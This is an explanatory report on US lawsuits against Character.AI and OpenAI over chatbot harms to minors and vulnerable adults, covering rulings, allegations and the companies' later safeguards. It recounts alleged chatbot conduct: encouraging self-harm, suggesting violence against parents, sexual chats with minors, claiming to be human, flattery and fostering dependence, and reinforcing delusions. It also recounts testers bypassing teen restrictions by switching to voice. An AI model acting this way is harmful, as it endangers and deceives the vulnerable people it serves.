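On 9 December 2024 Garcia's lawyers filed a second suit, for two Texas families. The *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024) alleged that Character.AI had encouraged a 17-year-old boy to harm himself and had presented killing his parents as a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. It also alleged the app had exposed an 11-year-old girl to sexual conversations. The boy's mother later told a US Senate subcommittee that her son is autistic and that hers was the second product-liability suit of its kind in the country (A.F. (2025), in *Testimony of A.F*).

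Besides money, the families asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company could show that it had fixed the defects. To support their design claim, they listed safer alternatives, including an adults-only service, parental controls, an easy way to report harm, and a mandatory subscription fee as a crude age check. They also wanted the characters to seem less human, which the company could do by stopping them from using "I", hesitating with "um" or displaying three dots as if someone were typing.

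The Texas case soon stalled over arbitration, a private procedure that companies often require in their terms of service. Google and Alphabet asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, according to The Texas Lawbook. One child's claims remained on hold until October 2025, when a judge let them proceed because the arbitrator had found that the arbitration clause did not cover them (Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)). The first major ruling therefore came in Garcia's case.

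### Why the judge did not treat the replies as protected speech

In January 2025 the defendants filed motions to dismiss. A motion to dismiss is a request for the judge to end a case before either side presents evidence, on the ground that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if all her allegations were true. Judge Conway heard arguments in April and ruled on 20 May.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. The amendment also protects people's right to receive speech, so the defendants did not need to show that a chatbot has rights. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert this right for its users. She compared the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a sales restriction on behalf of young male customers.

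The company also had to show that the chatbot's replies were speech. It compared them to video-game dialogue and social media interactions, both of which have received constitutional protection. Judge Conway said the company had not explained how the chatbot's replies were similar in the relevant way. Courts protect games because they communicate ideas, and the company had not shown "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

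Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion about content moderation by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. When a platform's owners write a rule to remove posts with a certain view, the software that applies it carries out the owners' expressive choice. Barrett asked whether this would still be true if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts qualified. Conway thought Character.AI's replies looked more like the second case, at least so far. She was "not prepared to hold" that they were speech at this stage, but she did not rule that they weren't.

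### The dispute over speech and design

The free-speech group FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls this analysis cursory and argues that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. For example, courts have refused to treat a video game as a defective product when a mother blamed it for her son's stabbing. The concern in such cases is that if a publisher must pay damages whenever a vulnerable person acts on a dark story, it will stop offering such stories to anyone.

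This concern applies to chatbots too. A user who writes a tragic romance with a character receives ideas and emotions whether or not a human chose each sentence. People also shape the replies by selecting the training data, writing the system instructions and creating the characters. If the alleged defect is that a character was too loving or too bleak, the "design" claim is about content. Even a rule against characters saying "I" would restrict how they speak.

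Garcia's side replied that she was challenging how the company built the app. An age check, a parental control or a button for reporting abuse does not prohibit any idea, and an adult could still have the same romance with the same character. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from one of the groups representing her, says the central question is whether the language model is a defective product.

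Judge Conway accepted a more limited version of this argument. Florida's product-liability law developed around physical goods, and courts generally do not count words or ideas as products. But a Florida court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product in a case where a man hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the app's design had distracted the driver. Conway likewise ruled that Character.AI was a product "so far as" Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that although conversations may have harmed Sewell, the alleged design defects made those conversations possible. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* treats the ruling as a departure from courts' traditional reluctance to apply strict liability to software.

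Her distinction works better for some of the alleged defects than for others. A jury can decide whether an app should have had parental controls without judging any of the chatbot's replies, but it could hardly avoid judging them when deciding whether a character was too affectionate. Character.AI's minimum age in the US was 13 and Sewell was 14, so even a perfect age check would have let him in. For the age-check claim, Garcia would have needed to show that the company should have excluded all minors or given them a more restricted app.

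### What survived and what stayed open

| Claim | Result | Judge Conway's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design | Continued | The app was a product for claims about its design |
| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia alleged that a warning would have led her to stop her son using the app |
| Negligence | Continued | Releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control |
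| Breach of a Florida law on simulated sexual activity shown online to under-16s | Continued | Neither side had properly argued whether the messages fell under the law |
| Deceptive practices | Continued | Characters insisted that they were real people, and Garcia alleged that her son believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | It was too early to say whether access to the app was adequate payment for Sewell's data |
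| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not aimed at Garcia |

Google also stayed in the case. If Garcia's allegations were true, Google could be liable as a component maker, because it had contributed technology to Character.AI and helped integrate it. It could also be liable for knowingly assisting the start-up, because its researchers had studied the dangers of the underlying model. Garcia had dropped her claims against Alphabet at the April hearing.

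Judge Conway left open whether the Florida court had power over the founders, both Californians. Garcia argued that it did because the company was effectively their "alter ego". The judge let her gather evidence on this and allowed the founders to raise their objection again after 90 days. *Litigation Case Study*, from the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that supports the suit, overstates the ruling by saying that it pierced the corporate veil, meaning that it set aside the legal separation between a company and its owners.

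The order did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death, because Judge Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. It also did not discuss Section 230. Garcia had tried to avoid a Section 230 defence from the start by pleading that Character.AI generates its own content rather than passing on other people's.

### Why surviving a motion to dismiss matters

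The ruling allowed the case to move into discovery, where Garcia's lawyers could ask what the company knew about its teenage users, which safeguards it had considered and why it had rejected any. As FIRE points out, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately. The company therefore faced the cost and exposure of litigation while the speech question remained open. FIRE's side of the debate considers this a harm, because an expensive lawsuit can discourage speech even if the speaker eventually wins.

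The ruling also made a settlement more valuable to the plaintiff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a case has a 40% chance of surviving the motion and, if it survives, a 25% chance of winning $20 million in damages. The company should expect to pay $2 million before the ruling and $5 million afterwards, although the evidence about the death has not changed. The company would also pay something to avoid legal fees and damaging disclosures.

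The law professor Eric Goldman predicted that the decision would encourage more suits, but warned that early victories like this one might offer plaintiffs "false hope" (Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). Families filed three more federal complaints against Character Technologies and Google on 15 and 16 September 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children*, 2025). These suits fit Goldman's prediction, though publicity about the first two cases could also have prompted them.

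The suits also brought political pressure. On 16 September both mothers testified before the Senate subcommittee, where Garcia (2025) criticised a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Center for Humane Technology counts seven states that introduced chatbot bills in 2025 and credits high-profile cases like these, but it offers little evidence to separate their effect from that of wider worry about AI.

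No court has found Character Technologies, its founders or Google liable for these harms. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, Law360 reported.

### Character.AI's new safeguards and the dates of the suits

| Date | Lawsuit | What Character Technologies did |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2024 | None yet | Tightened content settings; the app-store age rating rose from 12+ to 17+ |
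| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | Announced a crisis pop-up, a notice after an hour's use, clearer disclaimers and the removal of some characters |
| By 3 November 2024 | | Reworded the disclaimer to say that the chatbot is not a real person and that its replies are fiction |
| About 14 November 2024 | | Promised a separate model for under-18s |
| 9 December 2024 | Texas families sue | |
| 12 December 2024 | | Presented the model for minors and planned hourly reminders that teenagers could not dismiss |
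| After December 2024 | | Added "parental insights", a tool for parents |

The table shows announcement dates, which can differ from launch dates. In October, TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* described the hourly notice as a new feature, but the company promised it again in November, according to Futurism, a technology news site. Parental controls are also hard to date. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* described them as arriving with the model for minors, but the company's head of trust and safety said at the time that staff were still working on them (Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024)). Australia's online-safety regulator, eSafety, now lists the parental tool among the app's safety features.

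Character.AI's first safety changes came before any suit. According to the Texas complaint, users were objecting to stricter filters in July and August 2024. Sewell had died several months earlier, and the company was completing its deal with Google, so fear of litigation or Google's wishes may have played a part. No documents support either explanation.

The October package is a poor example of a company responding to a suit, even though both came on the same day. *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*, Anderson's (2024) summary of the announcement, reports that Character Technologies had "recently" installed the pop-up and said it had been investing in safety for six months. The company had an interest in saying so, but it could hardly have built everything in a day. The suit, or advance knowledge of it, more likely affected when the company announced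 the package.

The evidence that Garcia's suit contributed to the model for minors is stronger. The company promised the model about three weeks after she sued, and said in December that it had developed it within the past month. The Texas suit may have hastened the release, but it cannot have prompted the project, because the company had already promised the model by then. Critical press coverage in the same weeks is another possible explanation. The May 2025 ruling came too late to explain any of the changes made in 2024.

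A comparison with similar companies would help show whether the suits led to the later safeguards, but Character.AI was the only companion platform tested by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, that allowed teenagers. No internal documents have emerged that settle the question. In Graham's terms, the suits were probably a contributing cause of the safeguards, but there is not enough evidence to call them a necessary one.

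### Outside tests of the safeguards

The crisis pop-up performed badly at first. In late October 2024, Dupré's *After Teen's Suicide, Character.AI Is Still Hosting Dozens of Suicide-Themed Chatbots* reported on 16 conversations with characters that offered mental-health support. The pop-up appeared only three times, in response to just two specific phrases, and users could ignore it and keep chatting. After Futurism sent the company questions, more phrases began to trigger it. The timing suggests that a reporter's questions caused this change, more clearly than any of the dates above suggest that a lawsuit caused one.

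Disclaimers were also weak. The Texas families' lawyers reported that when a tester asked a character about the new wording, the character insisted it was a real person. The lawyers had an interest in that result, but Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), published in April with input from Stanford psychiatrists, reported a related problem: its independent testers had stopped noticing the disclaimer during their tests.

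By then the app seemed to respond better to open expressions of self-harm. Common Sense Media's testers generally received helpline information or another suitable reply. The app also refused many sexual prompts from testers posing as teenagers. The safeguards still missed less direct signs of distress. For some testers, switching from text to voice removed all the teenage restrictions, and one character engaged in sexual role-play with a tester who claimed to be 14. The company also relied on users to give their true age, so a child could avoid the model for minors by entering a false birth date.

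Futurism found a similar failure with an account set to age 14. A character joined in a conversation about self-harm, and no warning or helpline message appeared. These tests show that the restrictions were easy to get around several months after the company announced them. Because the testers used different prompts and deliberately looked for failures, their results cannot establish how often real teenagers met harmful replies or whether the rate fell. In October 2025 Character Technologies said it would end open-ended chat for under-18s (Nolan (2025)).

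## Lawsuits over ChatGPT and the changes OpenAI made, August 2025 to late 2026

Garcia's case concerned a companion chatbot built to play characters. On 26 August 2025, the parents of another teenager brought similar claims over ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that their son had first used for homework. Their case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, was filed in San Francisco and was the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI. The company promised new safeguards the same day and kept adding them over the following year, while dozens of other plaintiffs and several states sued.

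### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, which his parents' law firm, Edelson PC, filed in October 2025, alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant within a few months. It also alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods, offered to draft a suicide note, and urged him not to leave something in view that might have alerted his family. The lawyers chose these passages from thousands of chats, and no court has yet tested their account.

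The complaint makes seven claims. Four cover an alleged defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The fifth is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court order a company to change its conduct. In the wrongful death claim, the parents seek compensation for their own loss. The last claim, a survival action, continues the case Adam could have brought if he had lived. The defendants are three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whom the family cannot yet name. Besides damages, the parents want the court to order safeguards for minors and other vulnerable users.

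### The rules on self-harm and the testing of GPT-4o

The most specific allegations concern OpenAI's written rules for the chatbot. Guidelines from 2022 required it to refuse requests for self-harm content with a reply such as "I can't answer that". On 8 May 2024, five days before launching the model GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a longer public document on how its models should behave. Under the Model Spec, the chatbot should give users in distress "a space" to feel heard and should not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations, where the instruction was to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm".

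OpenAI's rules only partly support the claim by the family's lawyers that the company relaxed them to keep people chatting. The 2022 guidelines covered only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, whereas the lawyers claim in the complaint that they ruled out any discussion of suicide. The 2024 version also required the chatbot to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, and the 2025 version still prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. A flat refusal to discuss suicide can also leave a suicidal person without help.

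The instruction never to quit the conversation is harder to defend. It kept the chatbot talking even when its safeguards were failing and ending the chat might have been the safest choice. According to the complaint, Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The February change could have contributed to this, but his crisis could also have been getting worse for other reasons. Discovery might reveal OpenAI's motive for the changes.

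The complaint also alleges that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market and cut short its safety testing. It quotes one employee who said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and it reports that OpenAI's preparedness team admitted testing had been "squeezed". That team assesses catastrophic risks, so its remark does not show that OpenAI cut its tests on self-harm.

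The system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's tests that OpenAI published on 7 August 2025, is better evidence. According to the complaint, GPT-4o had scored 100% on self-harm instructions when each test was a single question. In tests with several rounds of conversation, it scored 73.5%. Those tests may also have been harder in other ways, but they were closer to how Adam used the chatbot. They also show that OpenAI had begun testing longer conversations before his parents sued.

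### OpenAI's answer

In its November 2025 answer to the court, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had misused the product, that he had risk factors for suicide long before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The complaint itself supports the point about earlier risk, since it quotes Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since about age 11. This makes causation harder to prove, though under California law the family need only show that the product was a substantial factor in his death, even if there were others. The misuse argument looks weaker because a manufacturer generally has to allow for foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI had written rules for exactly this kind of conversation.

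OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that its crisis-referral safeguard often worked as intended. But if OpenAI's systems recognised the danger that many times, the family can ask why the conversations continued and why nobody told his parents. ChatGPT had no way to alert a parent at the time.

### Which changes followed the lawsuits

| Date | Legal events | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
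| Early August 2025 | None yet over a death | Made GPT-5 the default model |
| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue | Admitted that safeguards can weaken in long chats; promised parental controls |
| 2 September 2025 | | Published a 120-day plan, including an expert council and the routing of sensitive chats to other models |
| 29 September 2025 | | Launched parental controls |
| October 2025 | The Raines amend their complaint | Reported better answers from an updated GPT-5; routing in use |
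| November 2025 | Seven more suits; OpenAI answers the Raines | |
| December 2025 | Two estates sue over a murder-suicide | |
| 20 January 2026 | | Began rolling out age prediction |
| February 2026 | A California court coordinates twelve cases | Retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT; promised alerts to an adult's trusted contact |
| 14 May 2026 | | Described safety notes that carry over between chats |
| 18 August 2026 | | Launched ChatGPT for Teens |
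| 13–14 October 2026 | Five more private suits; eight states sue | |

OpenAI came close to admitting that outside events changed its timing. Its 26 August post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), said that the company "had planned to share more after our next major update" but was speaking earlier because of "recent heartbreaking cases". The post did not mention the lawsuit, and OpenAI may also have had other cases in mind. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) recalls that a mother had written in the *New York Times* that month about her 29-year-old daughter's conversations with ChatGPT before the daughter's suicide. It is therefore difficult to separate the effect of the lawsuit from that of the press.

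OpenAI had begun work on several safeguards before the suit. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions, and OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it said gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. Three weeks before the suit, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company did not measure success by time spent, although it did track whether users came back daily, weekly or monthly. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), the plan of 2 September, said the work had "already been underway". OpenAI had started building tools for families and assembling the expert council earlier in the year.

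The suit probably affected the timing of OpenAI's parental controls more than their design, as with the safeguards that Character.AI announced on the day Garcia sued. On 2 September OpenAI promised the controls within a month, and it delivered them 27 days later. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), the company said that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had helped inform its approach. By then both officials and a bereaved family were pressing OpenAI, and pressure from either might have been enough to speed up the launch.

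Routing sensitive chats directly addressed the weakness that OpenAI had admitted. When software detects signs of acute distress, it passes the conversation to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user chose. Reasoning models take longer to work through the context before answering, and OpenAI said its tests showed that they follow safety rules more consistently. The company had announced the router before saying it would use it for people in distress, so this safeguard was probably quick to add.

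Age prediction also had a commercial purpose. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that the system would let it "treat adults like adults". The company was planning an Adult Mode with erotic content, which it could hardly offer without a way to keep minors out. Its wellbeing council unanimously objected to Adult Mode in January 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by The Decoder. OpenAI later postponed the feature indefinitely but said it was still coming.

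OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the coordinated lawsuits, in the same month as the court's coordination order. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default six months earlier and AI companies regularly retire old models.

ChatGPT for Teens matches the plaintiffs' complaints more closely. The families suing over GPT-4o object to its human-like manner, its flattery and the dependence they say it fostered. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with under-18s, encourage emotional dependence, or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. The launch also included study tools and homework reminders, which none of the plaintiffs had asked for, and OpenAI presented the product mainly as a way to learn.

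### How parental alerts work

To set up parental controls, a parent or a teenager aged 13 or over invites the other to link accounts. Once the other person accepts, the teenager's account automatically shows less graphic content, less romantic or violent role-play and fewer viral challenges. The parent can also set quiet hours or switch off voice, memory and image generation, but cannot read the teenager's conversations.

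To decide when to alert a parent, OpenAI uses software that looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm. If it finds any, a small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parent has opted out. In September 2025 the company was still working out when to call the emergency services if it could not reach a parent. In August 2026 it added alerts about eating disorders.

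Human reviewers are needed because dangerous conversations are rare, so even accurate software can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 of 100,000 teenagers are in danger in a given week. Software that catches 90% of them will flag 135. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in eight will be correct. Reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they never see the 15 teenagers the software missed. OpenAI acknowledges that some false alarms will reach parents and considers this better than staying silent.

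A bigger gap is that the alerts work only for linked accounts. A teenager can decline the invitation or unlink later, though the parent then receives a notice. Parents who don't know their child confides in a chatbot have little reason to send an invitation. An alert could also make things worse for a teenager whose distress comes from conflict at home.

OpenAI later offered adults a similar safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes an optional feature that lets adults name a friend, relative or caregiver. OpenAI may notify that person if its software and reviewers detect a serious concern. This could help people like the adults in the other lawsuits, but only if they sign up before a crisis.

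### How age prediction works and where it fails

Age prediction requires no action from a parent. A model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day it is active and how the person uses it. It may also consider the general topics of conversation, according to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Adam Raine's chats about schoolwork and the driving rules for teenagers would have been useful clues to his age.

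If the model estimates that a user is a minor, or cannot determine their age, ChatGPT applies the teenage protections. An adult can remove them by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and tells OpenAI only the user's date of birth or the result of the age check. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. For everyone else the estimate can change, so ChatGPT may apply the teenage protections to an adult's account after months of normal use.

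This improves on the date-of-birth boxes that Replika and Character.AI relied on, because a false birth date is no longer enough to pass as an adult. But according to The Decoder's summary of the *Journal* report, the system wrongly classed about 12% of minors as adults. With some 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people. The rule of choosing teenage mode in doubtful cases does not help them, since it applies only when the system flags its estimate as uncertain.

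OpenAI could catch more minors by setting the system to act on weaker evidence, but it would then misclassify more adults. ChatGPT has roughly 800 million adult users a week, so even a hypothetical 2% error rate would put about 16 million adults in teenage mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from misclassified adults, some of whom saw the check as an invasion of privacy. These errors also cost OpenAI money, because it shows no advertisements in teenage mode.

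### OpenAI's own figures on sensitive conversations

Two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated how often users show signs of a mental-health crisis and how much ChatGPT's answers had improved. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups. At the 900 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in February 2026, those rates would amount to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week.

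The company's headline claim was that undesired answers had fallen by 65% to 80%. It used three methods to measure the change.

| Type of conversation | Fall in undesired answers in real use | Fall according to clinicians | Acceptable answers in automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% before, 91% after |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% before, 92% after |
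| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% before, 97% after |

For the first measure, OpenAI estimated how often the new model's answers in recent real conversations broke its guidelines, compared with those of the 15 August version of GPT-5. For the second, psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations and compared the new model with GPT-4o. For the automated tests, OpenAI chose over 1,000 conversations of each type that were likely to produce bad answers.

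The clinicians' ratings are the most independent of the three, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. They show the smallest falls, even though they compare the new model with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already described as worse than GPT-5. The clinicians rated only hard cases, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from real use. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers, while two people choosing at random between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree about half the time.

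A 65% fall also means little without the starting rate, which OpenAI did not publish for real conversations. If 10% of answers were undesired before, 3.5% still are. OpenAI trained and graded the model using the same kind of guidelines, so a better score shows that the model learned the company's rules. None of the three measures shows whether fewer users came to harm.

The publication brought one change in testing that could last. OpenAI said it would add standard tests of every future model for emotional reliance and for mental-health emergencies other than suicide, alongside its existing suicide tests. Dependence and delusion are central to the lawsuits, but the new tests cannot have been a response to the seven November lawsuits, which came later.

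By May 2026 OpenAI was also addressing risks that build up across separate chats, a problem it had described on the day the Raines sued. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. A person who mentions suicide in one chat and asks a seemingly harmless question in the next may therefore get a more careful answer.

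In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases involving danger to others. Within a single long conversation, the gains were 50% and 16%, respectively. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so a wrong note could still affect later chats.

The May 2026 results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In October 2025 OpenAI had said that its models were more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. A score of 95% cannot rise by half, so the May 2026 tests must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones, so outsiders cannot use them to track progress from year to year. Since August 2026 the company's system cards have also included tests of how models respond to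 under-18s on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, but these too measure performance against OpenAI's own standards.

### Other families and other harms

In November 2025 the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had brought Garcia's case, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concerned people who had died, and three were brought by living plaintiffs who alleged psychological harm. Across the coordinated cases, plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and worsened users' mental health, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

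More suits of this kind followed in 2026. In June a Canadian mother sued over her daughter's death (Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). In July a man with bipolar disorder alleged that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). Other plaintiffs sued over shootings.

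Some plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate advice from the chatbot, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death. They say the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine and was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

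The medical cases point to a gap in OpenAI's changes, because helplines, parental alerts and distress detection do not protect a calm adult who asks about a prescription and believes the answer. These cases may also be harder to present as complaints about design alone, since the alleged harm comes directly from what the chatbot told the user.

On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more suits in San Francisco. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts a dozen earlier complaints by the same group. One of the new cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's ChatGPT sessions, and that the chatbot led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take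 Their Fight*). On 13 October, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data.

### The California proceeding and the federal case

Similar suits were pending in several counties, so the November plaintiffs asked to have them coordinated before one judge to avoid duplicated work and conflicting rulings. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) granted the request on 3 February and covered twelve cases, now known as proceeding No. 5431. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her.

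The same law firm, Edelson, represented both opponents and had not joined the petition. The Raines had the oldest case and could expect to lose time by waiting for the others. Their lawyers also risked losing control of the case, since the court would choose lead counsel for all the plaintiffs. A single proceeding would let OpenAI answer the same questions once instead of in four counties.

The order paused all twelve cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination judge took over. Such challenges are California's equivalent of the motion to dismiss in Garcia's case, and they give a defendant its first chance to argue that Section 230 or the First Amendment blocks a claim. The pause therefore postponed any early decision on those defences. The parties still had to try to resolve existing disputes about discovery. Three weeks later, in *An update on our mental health-related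 work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment and said that it would keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation".

OpenAI failed to stop a related case in federal court. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates blame ChatGPT, saying it confirmed Soelberg's delusion that his mother was plotting against him. First County Bank sued on behalf of Adams's estate in state court in December 2025. About three weeks later Emily Lyons, who represents Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

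In March 2026 OpenAI asked the federal judge to dismiss or pause the Lyons case because the state court was dealing with the same events, as Courthouse News reported. Federal courts may dismiss or pause a case for that reason only in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state cases would resolve every issue in the federal one (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). He pointed to differences in the alleged harms, including violence against another person as well as suicide.

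The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI was responsible for either death. It means OpenAI has to defend itself in two court systems, and a federal judge may rule on the company's liability for what its users do before the California court does. Adams's estate may have an advantage over the other plaintiffs. OpenAI can argue that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, but Adams died because of another person's conversations with it. On 1 December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines sued, KQED described the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

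## US inquiries, warning letters and demands for testing, August 2025 to October 2026

Officials can press a chatbot company without suing it. From August 2025, as the Raines' case was beginning, US senators, state attorneys general and the FTC sent letters and demands for information to most of the large American chatbot companies. The letters could not force a company to change its product, and the FTC could only force companies to answer its questions. Meta faced more of this pressure than most, and some of its internal messages later became public, so it is the best case for judging whether such pressure works.

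### Meta's rules on romantic conversations with children

Meta offers an assistant, Meta AI, and a range of AI characters, many of them created by users. In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which set out the chatbot replies that staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. The rules let the chatbots "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called the passages errors that contradicted its policies.

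Officials reacted within days. On 15 August Josh Hawley, who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. Hawley (2025) told Meta to preserve its records and to hand over, by 19 September, every draft of the rules and the documents showing who changed them, when and why. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. Their main practical demand was that company policies include protections against sexualising children, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). They also wrote, in a passage Quartz quoted, that the companies have "a legal obligation" to children "as consumers".

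Meta announced interim limits four days later. It would train its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers, and to refer them to expert help instead of discussing suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It would also limit teenagers to a small group of characters. The limits would reach English-speaking countries over the following weeks, according to Engadget's *Meta is re-training its AI so it won't discuss self-harm*.

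On 17 October 2025, Meta promised controls that would let parents turn off their children's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics their children discussed (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Parents would not be able to turn off the Meta AI assistant (Ortutay, 2025, *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*).

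On 23 January 2026, before it had delivered those controls, Meta said it would withdraw AI characters from teenagers worldwide until a new version was ready. The withdrawal would also cover users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age prediction classed as teenagers.

### How far official pressure explains Meta's changes

Meta made the first change, deleting the passages about romance, after reporters sent it questions, according to Reuters' *Meta curbs AI flirty chats, self-harm talk with teens* (2025). Officials did not prompt this change, since Meta made it before Hawley or the attorneys general sent their letters.

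Meta's interim limits had too many possible causes to isolate the effect of any one. The attorneys general had written four days before Meta announced the limits, which is enough time to influence an announcement but hardly enough to design a safeguard. Three days after their letter, Common Sense Media (2025) published tests in which Meta AI encouraged self-harm and ignored requests for support. A Meta spokesperson said the updates were "already in progress". Reuters' reporting also prompted both the Senate inquiry and the letter from the attorneys general, so some of the officials' influence originated with that reporting.

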